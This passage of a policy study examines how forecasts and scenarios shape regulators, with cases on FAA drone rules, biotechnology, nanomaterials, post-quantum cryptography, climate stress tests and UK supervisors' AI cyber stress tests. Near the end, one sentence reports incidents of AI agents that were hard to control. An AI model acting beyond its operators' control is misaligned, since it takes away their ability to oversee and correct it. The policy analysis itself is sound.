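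Planning for an extreme case can also make other dangers worse. Montgomery and Nelson cite research finding that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely event. Preparing for such an attack meant keeping weapons ready to launch at once, which raised the risk of an accidental launch. A regulator that wrote its AI rules around a single dramatic scenario could make a similar mistake, for example by moving inspectors away from more common failures.

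Defenders of scenarios usually reply that they are meant for situations in which nobody can give a sound probability. *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the Canadian government's foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, presents its scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions, not as predictions. Montgomery and Nelson agree with much of this, and consider scenarios appropriate where a probability is unknown or so low that people ignore it. Their example of a useful one is Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. It showed that hospitals could not handle a surge of patients and that state and federal officials would clash. Those lessons are useful in any large epidemic, even if a smallpox attack is very unlikely.

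Montgomery and Nelson recommend that officials commission a varied set of scenarios, including ordinary ones, and avoid heroic assumptions about technology. The advice against heroic assumptions is hard to apply to AI. A scenario that put AGI in the early 2030s would have looked heroic when they wrote, but the median Metaculus forecast has since moved to about that date.

The reply is convincing when a regulator uses scenarios to find gaps in its powers or preparations, but less so when it has to justify a binding rule. It also depends on readers leaving the probabilities open, which the Dutch officials who treated one scenario as the forecast did not do. According to the European Environment Agency's review, probabilities are likely to help when the scenarios differ in a few measurable ways and many different people will use them. They help less when a small group that the scenarios' developers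 know well is exploring detailed stories. A public consultation on a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model falls under certain duties, is much closer to the first case, while a workshop like the one in Ottawa is closer to the second.

### Conditions for use

Several conditions recur across this research, but most of it covers ministries, companies and intelligence agencies, and very little covers regulators. No study changed one condition while holding the others fixed, so the evidence for even the best-supported conditions comes from case histories and the judgment of people involved.

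| Condition | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has the job of using the forecast | The US prediction market lost its owner; public bodies often lack a single client for scenarios | Fairly strong |
| Users help to make it | Comparisons of environmental assessments | Moderate, because officials who join in may already be interested |
| It bears on a choice they can make | US interviews; a study of company managers | Moderate |
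| A senior official asks for it | US interviews; a Dutch minister's backing for a 1988 environmental study | Weak to moderate |
| It comes with its reasoning | Requests from several US interviewees, few of whom saw a lack of transparency as the main obstacle | Weak |
| The agency has the resources to act | The European expert panel | Weak as evidence about foresight |

Accuracy is not on the list because analysts ignored the American forecasts even though they were accurate. Accuracy may still be necessary, and almost half the interviewees thought that better knowledge of the forecasts' track record would have helped.

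A legal duty for analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them could create the first condition. Sixty percent of the American interviewees supported such a duty. One interviewee said of work inside the intelligence agencies that "the only stuff that comes out is mandated". Others feared that analysts would treat the duty as a formality or resist the forecasts more.

Dutch law requires ministries to use the scenario with the highest traffic growth when they assess how new infrastructure will affect air quality. This prevents officials from ignoring that scenario, but also from choosing a more likely one. If traffic grows more slowly, the air will be cleaner than planned, and the government may have spent too much on protecting it. A comparable law on AI could oblige a regulator to plan for the fastest forecast of progress even after evidence suggested that progress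 would be slower. A less strict duty to consider a range of forecasts and give reasons would avoid this, but would leave officials freer to settle on the forecast they prefer.

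## Case studies: drones, biotechnology, nanomaterials and cryptography

Evaluations of foresight can show whether officials read a forecast, but they rarely trace its path to a rule, as case histories can. In the four cases here, American agencies had to respond to predictions about a technology under statutes that fit the technology poorly or left the timing open. The drone case gets the most space because the documents are unusually complete and the agency used a sales forecast to justify issuing a rule without the usual consultation.

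### Congress's deadline for drones

In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to integrate civil drones safely into American airspace by September 30, 2015, and to issue a rule on small drones, those under 55 pounds, by August 2014. By setting these deadlines, Congress was in effect forecasting that the technology and the standards would be ready in time.

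In *FAA Faces Significant Barriers to Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014), the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded, fifteen months before the main deadline, that the FAA would miss both dates. The agency had finished 9 of the Act's 17 tasks on drones, most of them late. A drone has no pilot on board to see and avoid other aircraft, and no mature technology could do this automatically. Drones could also lose their radio link to the ground, as a Navy helicopter drone did in 2010 before it flew into restricted airspace around Washington. An advisory committee had worked on minimum performance standards for over nine years without reaching agreement. In a 2012 simulation of small and medium-sized airports, adding only four drones significantly affected safety and controllers' workload.

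The auditors were right. The FAA published the small-drone rule in June 2016, 22 months late, and it still required operators to keep their drones in sight. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* still describes full integration as something the agency is working towards. The deadline may have made the FAA start sooner, but it could not produce a working collision-avoidance system.

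The audit also cites an FAA forecast that the United States would have roughly 7,500 active drones in five years. Eighteen months later, the agency estimated that Americans would buy 1.6 million hobby drones in 2015 alone. The two figures may not cover the same aircraft, because the FAA had long left hobbyists to voluntary guidelines. Still, an agency planning for 7,500 drones has little reason to build a mass registration system.

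### A forecast of Christmas sales

In late September 2015, FAA official Rich Swayze said at an airline industry event that people might give as many as a million toy drones as Christmas presents. According to AVweb, an aviation news site, he had heard the figure from "several sources" and planned to ask Walmart to have its sales staff tell buyers about safety. The press repeated the number at once, for example in *The number of drones expected to sell during the holidays is scaring the government* (Addady, 2015).

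On October 19 the government announced that owners would have to register their drones, a much stronger measure than advice from shop assistants. A task force of 25 to 30 people from industry, government and other groups had until November 20 to recommend how registration should work. The FAA published the rule on December 16, about eleven weeks after Swayze's remarks. It covered drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds. Hobbyists paid $5 to register online and put the same registration number on every drone they owned. Those who failed to register risked fines and up to three years in prison.

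The FAA had to show good cause to issue the rule without prior consultation, and its argument relied heavily on a forecast. Its *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) estimates that 1.6 million hobby drones would be sold that year, about half of them in the last quarter. Roughly 800,000 new drones would therefore start flying within weeks, many of them operated by people who knew nothing about airspace. The agency argued that the extra risk during a consultation outweighed the benefit of holding one. It had asked the public for information about registration in October, and it accepted comments on the finished rule until January 15, 2016.

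The forecast influenced the design as well as the timing. The FAA's existing registry was paper-based, and the agency said its staff could not quickly process the expected number of applications, so it built an online system. Most of the other details came from the task force. In the FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Registration Rule Press Call*, officials say they adopted the vast majority of the task force's recommendations, including those on the minimum age, the exemption for very light drones and the single registration number for each hobbyist.

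### Forecast or near misses?

Public evidence of a forecast's influence is rarely much stronger than this. The forecast came before the decision, the official document relies on it, and the agency adopted a different measure from the one Swayze had described. But Swayze already had the million-drone figure when he described the plan to educate buyers. The forecast alone therefore does not explain why the FAA moved to compulsory registration three weeks later, unless officials were already preparing it privately.

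Drone incidents are the obvious rival explanation for the October decision to require registration. The FAA received 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights in 2014 and 1,133 in the first eleven months of 2015. In 2015, a drone crashed on the White House grounds in January, drones near a California forest fire grounded firefighting aircraft for two and a half hours in June, and another drone injured a baby in Pasadena in September. The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx Announces Unmanned Aircraft Registration Requirement* (2015) cites reports like these to justify the decision and does not mention Christmas sales. Members of Congress were also pressing for a way to trace a drone's operator, according to Roll Call (2015).

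Drone incident reports were still rising quickly when the rule came out, but their growth had slowed, although the FAA wrote in December that they had "escalated at an increasing rate" over the past several months. The agency's own table shows reports peaking at 193 in August and falling to 96 in November. Drone flying is seasonal, so a fairer comparison is with the same month a year earlier. Reports were 6.4 times as numerous in August as in August 2014, and 2.9 times as numerous in November as a year earlier.

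The most plausible explanation is that the incidents convinced the FAA to require drone registration and the sales forecast convinced it to do so before Christmas. In that case, the forecast mainly affected timing and procedure. The published documents neither confirm nor rule out this explanation, but a memo from early October could.

### How accurate the FAA's numbers were

The same rule contains longer-term forecasts, which have proved inaccurate. The FAA expected sales of commercial drones to reach nearly 11 million units by 2020, about 40 percent of all drones sold that year, and noted that this assumed few restrictions on flying. It also expected hobby sales of 1.9 million in 2016 and growth of 23 percent a year. At that rate, hobby sales would reach about 4.3 million in 2020, making the commercial share roughly 70 percent, not 40. Commenters might have caught the inconsistency if the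 FAA had consulted on the rule before issuing it.

Three months later the agency published a much lower forecast of 4.3 million hobby and 2.7 million commercial drones flying in 2020, according to *7 Million Drones Will Fly Over US in 2020, Says FAA* (Crowe, 2016). The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a chapter of its forecast for 2021 to 2041, reports that owners had registered about 488,000 commercial drones by the end of 2020, when the FAA estimated the hobby fleet at 1.44 million. The revised forecast was too high by a factor of about 5.5 for commercial drones and 3 for hobby drones. Sales, registrations and aircraft in use are different measures, and some owners never register, but these differences are unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

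The error affected the case for the rule. The FAA calculated that the online system would save $327 million through 2020, compared with using the paper registry for commercial drones alone. That estimate depended on how many drones the agency expected. There were far fewer, so the saving was probably much smaller. The claim about the coming weeks was easier to defend, because retailers already knew what they were stocking for Christmas. The agency's forecasts have since improved. Its predictions for 2020, made a year ahead, were within about 4 percent for both kinds of drone, though by then it had several years of registrations to extrapolate from.

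### Taylor v. Huerta

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the registration rule in court without a lawyer. Under section 336 of the 2012 Act, the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The FAA replied that a much older law already required owners to register all aircraft, and that it was only starting to enforce that law against hobbyists, which it had previously chosen not to do.

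The D.C. Circuit ruled for Taylor on May 19, 2017. In *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, Judge Kavanaugh (2017) wrote for the court that the FAA had never applied the older law to model aircraft. The rule created new duties, fees and penalties for people who had had no obligations to the agency. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he wrote. The judges accepted that registration might well improve safety to some degree, but held that this could not override the statute's text, so they did not need to examine the sales forecast.

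By then about 760,000 hobbyists had registered, according to *That Won't Fly*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Kelley Drye. Congress restored the rule in a defence bill in December 2017 and repealed section 336 in October 2018. The forecast may have had some indirect influence, because legislators were deciding whether to keep a working registry with hundreds of thousands of names, which is easier than deciding to create one. An agency should not count on Congress to restore a rule, and for seven months the FAA had no power to make hobbyists covered by section 336 register.

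Taylor also challenged the 2016 small-drone rule, and lost. Garland (2018), in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, explained that section 336 protected only model aircraft that met five conditions, such as giving way to crewed aircraft and following a community organisation's safety guidelines. The 2016 rule exempted those aircraft, and another section of the Act directed the agency to set safety requirements for the rest. The agency lost the earlier case and won this one, within fourteen months and under the same Act, because only the 2016 rule left out the aircraft that Congress had put off limits.

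### Drones beyond the operator's sight

Drones must fly out of their operator's sight to make deliveries or carry out long pipeline inspections. As of February 2026, each operator still needed a waiver or exemption for such flights, according to GAO's *FAA Planning Efforts Should Address How Drones Will Communicate with and Avoid Other Aircraft* (2026). In 2024, Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a general rule and another 16 months after the proposal to finish it.

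The FAA published the proposal on August 7, 2025, nearly 11 months late. The final deadline was counted from publication, so it moved from about January 2026 to December 7, 2026. President Trump had ordered the agency to finish by February 1, 2026, but it missed that date, which DroneXL (2026) blames on a dispute over right of way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones. The agency reopened consultation on this point in January 2026, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. A pilots' association wanted a supplemental proposal, which would have taken even longer.

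The final rule went to the White House for review on July 10 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). It was still there when the deadline passed (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). An industry group complained that operators had built their plans around the deadline.

In 2014, the auditors' experts called how a drone and another aircraft avoid each other the most pressing technical problem. Nearly the same question remains unresolved in 2026. The audit was a better guide to the next decade than Congress's deadline, probably because it named a specific obstacle, so anyone could check whether the FAA had overcome it.

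### Biotechnology: a study that agencies asked for

In 2015 the White House told the EPA, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to modernise how they regulated biotechnology, and the three agencies commissioned a study of the products they could expect in the next five to ten years. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, published it in 2017 as *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology*. The expert committee expected many more products, and less familiar ones, including engineered organisms released into the open environment, and warned that they could overwhelm the agencies. The committee gave no probabilities, so its study was more foresight than forecast.

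The agencies had to fit these products into laws on pesticides, toxic chemicals, food, drugs and plant pests. The USDA's rules depended largely on whether a developer had used genetic material from a plant pest. A developer who didn't use such material could often avoid review, whatever the new plant was like. In 2020 the USDA replaced these rules with a system based more on a plant's traits, and exempted some changes that conventional breeding could also produce. In December 2024 a federal court in California vacated the new rule because the USDA had not adequately justified it. The decision restored the old rules more than seven years after the study.

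The study probably did not cause the 2020 rule. The USDA had proposed a revision in January 2017, two months before the study appeared, then withdrew it that November and published a different proposal in 2019. Developers wanted lighter regulation, and a presidential order of June 2019 required it. The other agencies' measures have similar histories. The EPA exempted some plants with built-in pest resistance in 2023, following the same presidential order. In 2024 the FDA revised its guidance on animals with altered DNA, but it had published a draft before the study came out.

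The study probably had more conceptual than instrumental use, since it gave the agencies a shared list of products to prepare for. They had asked for it because reform was already on their agendas. That made them more likely to read it, but it also makes the study's own effect hard to isolate. Even a good description of future products could not make up for the USDA's failure to explain the exemptions in its rule.

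### Nanomaterials: the slow route to a reporting rule

Nanomaterials are substances engineered at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, at which chemicals can behave in unfamiliar ways. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering warned that free nanoparticles might be more toxic than the same chemical in larger pieces, and recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances. The warning had no date and, like the biotechnology study, no probability.

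The EPA could respond under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which allowed it to require manufacturers to report what they knew about a chemical. The Act did not require the agency to use this power for nanomaterials or set a deadline for doing so. In January 2008, the agency chose a weaker response. It decided that a nanoscale version of a chemical already on the market was not legally new if it had the same molecular identity, so manufacturers did not have to notify the EPA before making it. It also started a voluntary reporting programme. About 30 companies took part in the first year, and the EPA concluded that most nanomaterials on the market had gone unreported.

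The EPA proposed compulsory reporting in 2015 and issued the rule in January 2017, more than twelve years after the British warning. Companies had to report once on how much of each nanomaterial they made, how people might be exposed, and any health effects they already knew of. The rule did not require new tests or restrict any material.

The failure of the voluntary programme explains the 2017 rule better than the original warning does, because it gave the EPA direct evidence that companies would not report unless they had to. Without the warning, though, the agency might not have asked them to report at all. A reporting rule also suits a vague forecast, because the EPA only had to show that it needed information to find out whether nanomaterials were dangerous. That information could later support or weaken the case for stricter measures.

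### Cryptography: dates without a statute

Most secure websites and government systems have relied on RSA and related encryption methods, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Nobody is known to have built one. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for federal civilian systems, published a draft timetable for replacing the most common strength of RSA. NIST would deprecate it after 2030, meaning that agencies should stop relying on it, and disallow it after 2035.

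Congress did not set these dates. They rest on forecasts about quantum computers and on estimates of how long the replacement will take. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the reasoning into a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break it. There is a problem if

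*x* + *y* > *z*

because attackers can copy encrypted data now and read it later. Suppose an agency starts in 2026, needs eight years to switch, and handles records that must stay secret for ten. Records encrypted with the old method in 2034 must then be safe until 2044. One forecaster may expect a suitable quantum computer in 2033 and another in 2040, but both would tell the agency to start immediately. Officials can therefore act without settling which forecast is right, as long as both dates fall before 2044.

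Forecasts are only part of the explanation. A 2022 White House memorandum had already set 2035 as the target for federal systems, and NIST built its timetable around that date. Practical limits also matter. CyberScoop quotes an official who said that progress through the queue of encryption products awaiting approval had come despite staff losses. NIST (2025) acknowledges significant difficulties in adapting applications to new algorithms during the switch, and recommends designing systems so that their encryption is easier to replace.

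The timetable also assumes that the replacements are secure, and in 2026 AI systems began to test that assumption. In July, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had recovered keys equivalent to the secret signing keys in two test cases of HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) stresses that NIST had not adopted HAWK and that the attack affected no system in use.

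Anthropic's results of November 30 concerned the standards more directly. An AI model had found a much faster quantum method for certain problems on structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind NIST's main replacements for RSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the method does not break those standards. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep switching to the new standards. NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in them. The same week, according to The Record (2026), American officials called for a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption already in use.

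A weakness in the old encryption is a reason to retire it sooner, but a weakness in the new encryption is a reason to check it for longer or to use both kinds together. NIST can revise its timetable in either direction without asking Congress, which is an advantage over the FAA. But an earlier date would leave suppliers less time, and companies may invest less in meeting a date they expect to change.

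### Comparing the cases

| Case | Prediction | What the law allowed | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone registration | 1.6 million hobby sales in 2015 | Registering aircraft, but no rules on model aircraft | Rule struck down for hobbyists, then restored by Congress | About 11 weeks to the rule, two years to a firm legal basis |
| Drone integration | Congress expected it by 2015 | An express order to integrate drones | No final rule yet on flights beyond the operator's sight | More than 14 years so far |
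| Biotechnology | More and stranger products in 5 to 10 years | Old powers over plant pests, pesticides and drugs | New USDA rule, vacated in 2024 | Three years to the rule |
| Nanomaterials | Possible toxicity, with no date | Demanding existing information, with no deadline | One-time reporting | More than 12 years |
| Cryptography | Quantum computers will break RSA | NIST chooses its own dates | Retirement planned from 2030 | Under way |

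The FAA responded fastest, to a forecast about the next few weeks. Like the Brazilian mayors who learned about tax reminders, it had a cheap remedy available, which cost each hobbyist $5. It also had the weakest legal basis of any agency in the table, so its speed doesn't show that the forecast fit its mandate. The EPA had clear authority to collect information on nanomaterials but, with no deadline from Congress and no date in the warning, took more than twelve years to use it.

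NIST acted despite uncertainty about timing because its choice was the same under most plausible dates. Forecasts of advanced AI could likewise help a regulator if a measure takes years to prepare and is worth having whether the capability arrives in 2030 or 2040. They would help less where an early rule is likely to cover the wrong products, since waiting then has some value.

### The selection problem

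These cases don't show how often forecasts influence regulators. They are well known partly because someone made a memorable prediction and an agency later acted on the subject. Case studies seldom cover forecasts that agencies ignored or forecasts of problems that never appeared.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose agencies receive 200 forecasts about new technologies over ten years, and 12 of them precede a rule on the same subject, but the agencies would have issued 8 of those rules anyway because of accidents, court orders or instructions from the president. The forecasts made a difference in 4 of 200 cases, or 2 percent. A researcher who studies only the 12 rules and correctly identifies the rival causes will still find influence in a third of them. One who treats every citation of a forecast as evidence of influence may find it in all 12.

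A better study would begin with the forecasts. Researchers could list every prediction in ten years of the FAA's annual forecasts, or every warning in one year of a government's horizon scans, and then trace what the responsible agencies did about each. They would need to include predictions that proved wrong, such as the FAA's forecast of 7,500 drones. Learning what FAA staff did not prepare for because of that forecast might reveal as much about influence as the registration rule does.

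## Financial supervisors: from climate scenarios to AI scenarios

Financial supervisors, the regulators that oversee banks, insurers and markets, routinely use scenarios. In a stress test, the supervisor describes a severe hypothetical shock and banks calculate how much they would lose. *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* (Lyon, 2026) describes a scenario in which world trade fractures, inflation soars and British output collapses. The aim is to find out whether the financial system could withstand such a shock, so the supervisor doesn't need to think it is likely.

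British supervisors have narrow mandates. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, must keep the firms it regulates safe and sound and help to protect insurance policyholders. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee must protect the stability of the financial system. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a separate body, deals with how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Parliament created none of them to deal with climate change or AI, but they have taken up both by asking how each could affect the firms they oversee and those firms' customers.

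### Shared climate scenarios

Many supervisors take their climate scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group launched in December 2017. It had 147 member central banks and supervisors by December 2025 (NGFS, 2025). Its scenarios combine models of the climate, energy and the economy. They cover transition risks, which come from the move away from fossil fuels, and physical risks, which come from warming itself. For example, a bank faces transition risk if a carbon tax could bankrupt a steelmaker it has lent to, and physical risk if a flood could ruin houses that secure its mortgages.

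Supervisors that use the network's shared scenarios do not have to build their own climate models, and the network updates the scenarios regularly. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists the supervisors that had used them in stress tests. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada used the second edition, Singapore's supervisor used the third, and the supervisors of Hong Kong and Japan used the fourth.

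### The Bank of England's 2021 exercise

In June 2021 the Bank of England gave three 30-year climate scenarios to a group of large insurers and to seven large banks and building societies, which made about 70 percent of bank loans to British households and businesses. The Bank's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) describes what happened at each stage.

The Bank started from three NGFS scenarios and added more economic detail:

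| Scenario | Climate policy | Carbon price per tonne | Warming after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early action | Tightens gradually from the start | From about $30 to just under $900 | 1.8 °C |
| Late action | Starts ten years later, then tightens suddenly | $30 until 2030, then over $1,000 by 2050 | 1.8 °C |
| No additional action | Nothing new | No new carbon taxes | 3.3 °C |

The late start also causes a short recession, with British unemployment at 8.5 percent. The scenario with no additional action is deliberately severe, because it moves warming that would occur later in the century forward to 2050.

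The firms then estimated their losses. Banks studied their largest corporate borrowers one by one, including the borrowers' plans for cutting emissions, and projected how many loans would go bad. They had to assume that their lending would stay as it was at the end of 2020 for all 30 years. No bank would do this, and the assumption probably made losses look larger, but it made the results easier to interpret. In a second round of submissions, the Bank explored how firms would respond to each scenario.

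The banks' losses were highest in the late-action scenario. Their loss rates more than doubled, adding about £110 billion in losses. Forty percent of those extra losses came in the first five years of the transition, or roughly £9 billion a year for the seven lenders together. Across all firms and scenarios, climate losses reduced annual profits by an average of 10 to 15 percent. The Bank concluded that banks and insurers could bear the costs of the transition without much effect on their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

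These figures are very uncertain, and the £110 billion is best read as a rough estimate. When banks estimated losses on the same corporate customers, the most cautious estimates were on average about ten times as high as the least cautious. The Bank's staff also calculated that the increase in British insurance losses could be up to four times what insurers had submitted.

The Bank responded by giving each firm feedback and using the findings to judge whether firms met the PRA's 2019 expectations on climate risk. It also planned a research conference on climate change and capital, but stated that the exercise "will not be used to set capital requirements". On the five levels of effect, the scenarios changed what supervisors paid attention to and put capital on the agenda for further study, but did not change binding requirements. More than four years later, *Central banks could use capital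 buffers to protect against climate risks* (De Meulemeester, 2026), an article about the network's updated guide for supervisors, still presented these buffers as an option.

### Is climate change a supervisor's business?

Supervisors defend this work by arguing that they are legally required to keep banks safe, and must therefore examine floods and carbon taxes because both can make borrowers default. But the Bank of England says that governments, businesses and households are responsible for tackling the causes of climate change, and that capital requirements are a poor tool for reducing emissions.

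Critics reply that supervisors have drifted from protecting banks into making climate policy, which their statutes do not authorize. The US Federal Reserve withdrew from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) on January 17, 2025, according to Pielke in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*. The Fed explained that the network's work had spread to issues outside the Fed's statutory mandate. The NGFS's later publications give this complaint some support. Those listed for 2026 include reports on monetary policy, water scarcity and damage to nature, which are less directly related to a particular bank's safety than flood damage to the homes that secure its mortgages.

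The Fed's statute had not changed since it joined in December 2020, though, so the wording of its mandate cannot explain the timing of its departure. It left three days before President Trump returned to office, and politics is another obvious explanation. Because membership is voluntary, the Fed did not have to justify leaving in a rulemaking record, and no court reviewed its reasons.

The British mandate is also somewhat wider than the American one. The Financial Policy Committee has a secondary objective to support the government's economic policy, which in 2022 included helping the financial system support the move to net-zero emissions. The Fed has no equivalent duty, so the same scenario can be easier to justify in Britain than in the United States.

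The results of the 2021 exercise support the critics on indirect effects. Banks said they would cut lending to oil and gas extraction in all three scenarios, and the Bank worried that credit could shrink faster than investment in cleaner energy grew. Most of these plans predated the exercise, but a supervisor that repeatedly asks about a risk may still change what banks finance without making any rule.

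### A retracted study

In November 2024 the NGFS published the fifth edition of its climate scenarios with a new damage function, a formula that converts changes in the climate into lost economic output. The function came from one study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, published in *Nature* earlier that year. The NGFS (2024) chose it because it used newer data and covered rainfall and temperature swings as well as average temperature. The function also allowed a climate shock to hold back an economy for up to ten years.

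With the change, the new edition put losses at about 15 percent of global output by 2050 and 30 percent by 2100, around three times the earlier estimates, according to *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* by Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies climate risk in finance. Carbon Tracker thought even these figures were far too low.

In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques of the study. One showed that the results depended heavily on a single country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. The other argued that the study understated its uncertainty because it treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they are. The network put a warning on its website the same month. *Nature* retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. The three researchers broadly accepted the criticisms in a statement that their institute's press office sent to Retraction Watch, and said that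 their changes were too substantial for a correction (PIK, 2025). They planned to submit a new version.

The NGFS answered that its scenarios "are not forecasts" and asked users to take the retraction into account. A scenario as a whole is not a forecast, since nobody claims that governments will follow one particular path, but the damage function does predict how much output a given amount of warming will destroy. That prediction can be wrong whichever path governments choose. A bank that scaled its expected losses to the NGFS figures would have roughly tripled them in late 2024, then found thirteen months later that the study behind the increase had been withdrawn.

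Critics had asked beforehand why the network relied on one paper. In *Too Big to Fail*, Pielke cites the objection that economists have not agreed on any damage function, and that a test of 800 plausible versions gave results from large gains to large losses. *Recalibrating climate risk*, which favours stronger warnings about climate damage, also finds single estimates unreliable, because researchers extrapolate from about 1 °C of past variation and estimates for 3 °C of warming can differ fourteenfold. The experts it draws on want ranges instead. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that the threat remains even if the size of the damage is disputed, which is also compatible with using a range.

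The scenarios' separate parts limited the harm, because the estimates of transition risk mostly did not depend on the study. The network's short-term scenarios did not depend on it either. The harm was also limited because none of the stress tests on Forvis Mazars' list used the fifth edition, although some supervisors may have adopted it after the list appeared. The Bank's 2021 results are unaffected because they predate the study by two years. Supervisors had also mostly kept climate scenarios out of capital requirements, which probably helped. If a capital rule had rested on the study, banks could have challenged the rule in court, and the supervisor might have had to rewrite it.

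The network promised a new method by the end of 2026 and set up an independent scientific committee. In October, its publication list did not yet include the new long-term scenarios. A regulator that uses forecasts of AI progress could avoid the same problem by running its analysis with several of them from the start and recording which conclusions would change if one failed.

### AI stress tests

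Supervisors already had a method for working with scenarios when AI became a concern. In February 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, opened an inquiry into AI in financial services. The inquiry received 84 written submissions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). In its report of January 20, 2026, the committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach that risked serious harm. More than three quarters of British financial firms were using AI by then, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026).

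The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests specifically for AI-driven market shocks. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the committee also asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026 on what firms using AI owe consumers and who in a firm is accountable for any harm.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on April 1 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting but agreed that stress tests were valuable. She wrote that the Bank was using scenarios to study how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and markets, and would ensure that its broader stress tests covered a wide range of those outcomes. It was also adding AI to its tests of firms' cyber defences and working with other countries on simulations of AI trading agents. If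 many agents react to bad news in the same way, they could all sell at once and deepen a fall in prices. Breeden did not promise the separate market test that the committee had asked for.

The MPs' committee deserves only limited credit for the Bank's interest in AI stress tests. Breeden had discussed them in a speech in October 2024, fifteen months before the committee reported, and the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had written about them in April 2025. The MPs pressed the Bank to explain itself in public, which is an effect on attention.

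In the autumn, the Bank of England had still not decided whether to run the market test. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report from October 21, says AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies. In November the Financial Policy Committee again warned that AI agents could amplify market stress, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

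The committee's request about outside suppliers shows how a mandate can depend on another body. Since late 2024 the Bank and the FCA have had rules for "critical third parties", companies such as cloud providers whose failure could threaten the financial system. But the rules cover a company only after the Treasury designates it, and the Treasury had designated none by the time of Breeden's letter. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Even if a scenario convinced the Bank that a cloud provider's failure would threaten the financial system, the Bank would have no direct power over that provider until the Treasury designated it.

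### AI models that can attack banks

UK authorities moved faster on cybersecurity. On May 15, 2026, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury warned in a joint statement published by the FCA that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do in cyber operations, at greater speed and lower cost. They expected the risk to grow as models advanced, and told firms to strengthen their defences, including their ability to contain and recover from attacks.

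Supervisors elsewhere reached similar conclusions. *When Machines Attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, explains that these models can find serious flaws and build working attacks by themselves, but also help defenders find flaws sooner. A BIS bulletin, *A Mythos moment?* (2026), suggests that the costs may favour attackers, but says the medium-term risk depends on who gets the best models and the computing power to run them. According to FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*, Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, raised the subject with the G20 governments as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

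The Bank's latest measures appeared in late November. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 stress test of cyber and operational resilience will include a frontier AI scenario. The test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore services such as payments. The Bank is also updating CBEST, its programme of realistic attacks on firms' systems, and has scheduled a December exercise in which the authorities will practise dealing with several AI-related incidents at once. In July it launched a forum where firms with access to advanced models can share what they learn with supervisors.

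This is an effect on content, because the Bank changed what a test will cover. The rulebook has not changed. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA are consulting until February 26, 2027 on cyber risk guidance that explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new ones.

Forecasts probably influenced this less than existing models did. Bailey said AI had been "a very big issue for us in terms of cyber" since the spring, and the joint statement begins with what current models can do. By November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also cited recent incidents in which AI agents had been hard to control. Expectations still mattered for a test planned for 2027. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 percent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

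The MPs wanted a test of market shocks, but the Bank has confirmed one of cyberattacks, where it had evidence of a present danger and an established testing method.

### The Mills Review

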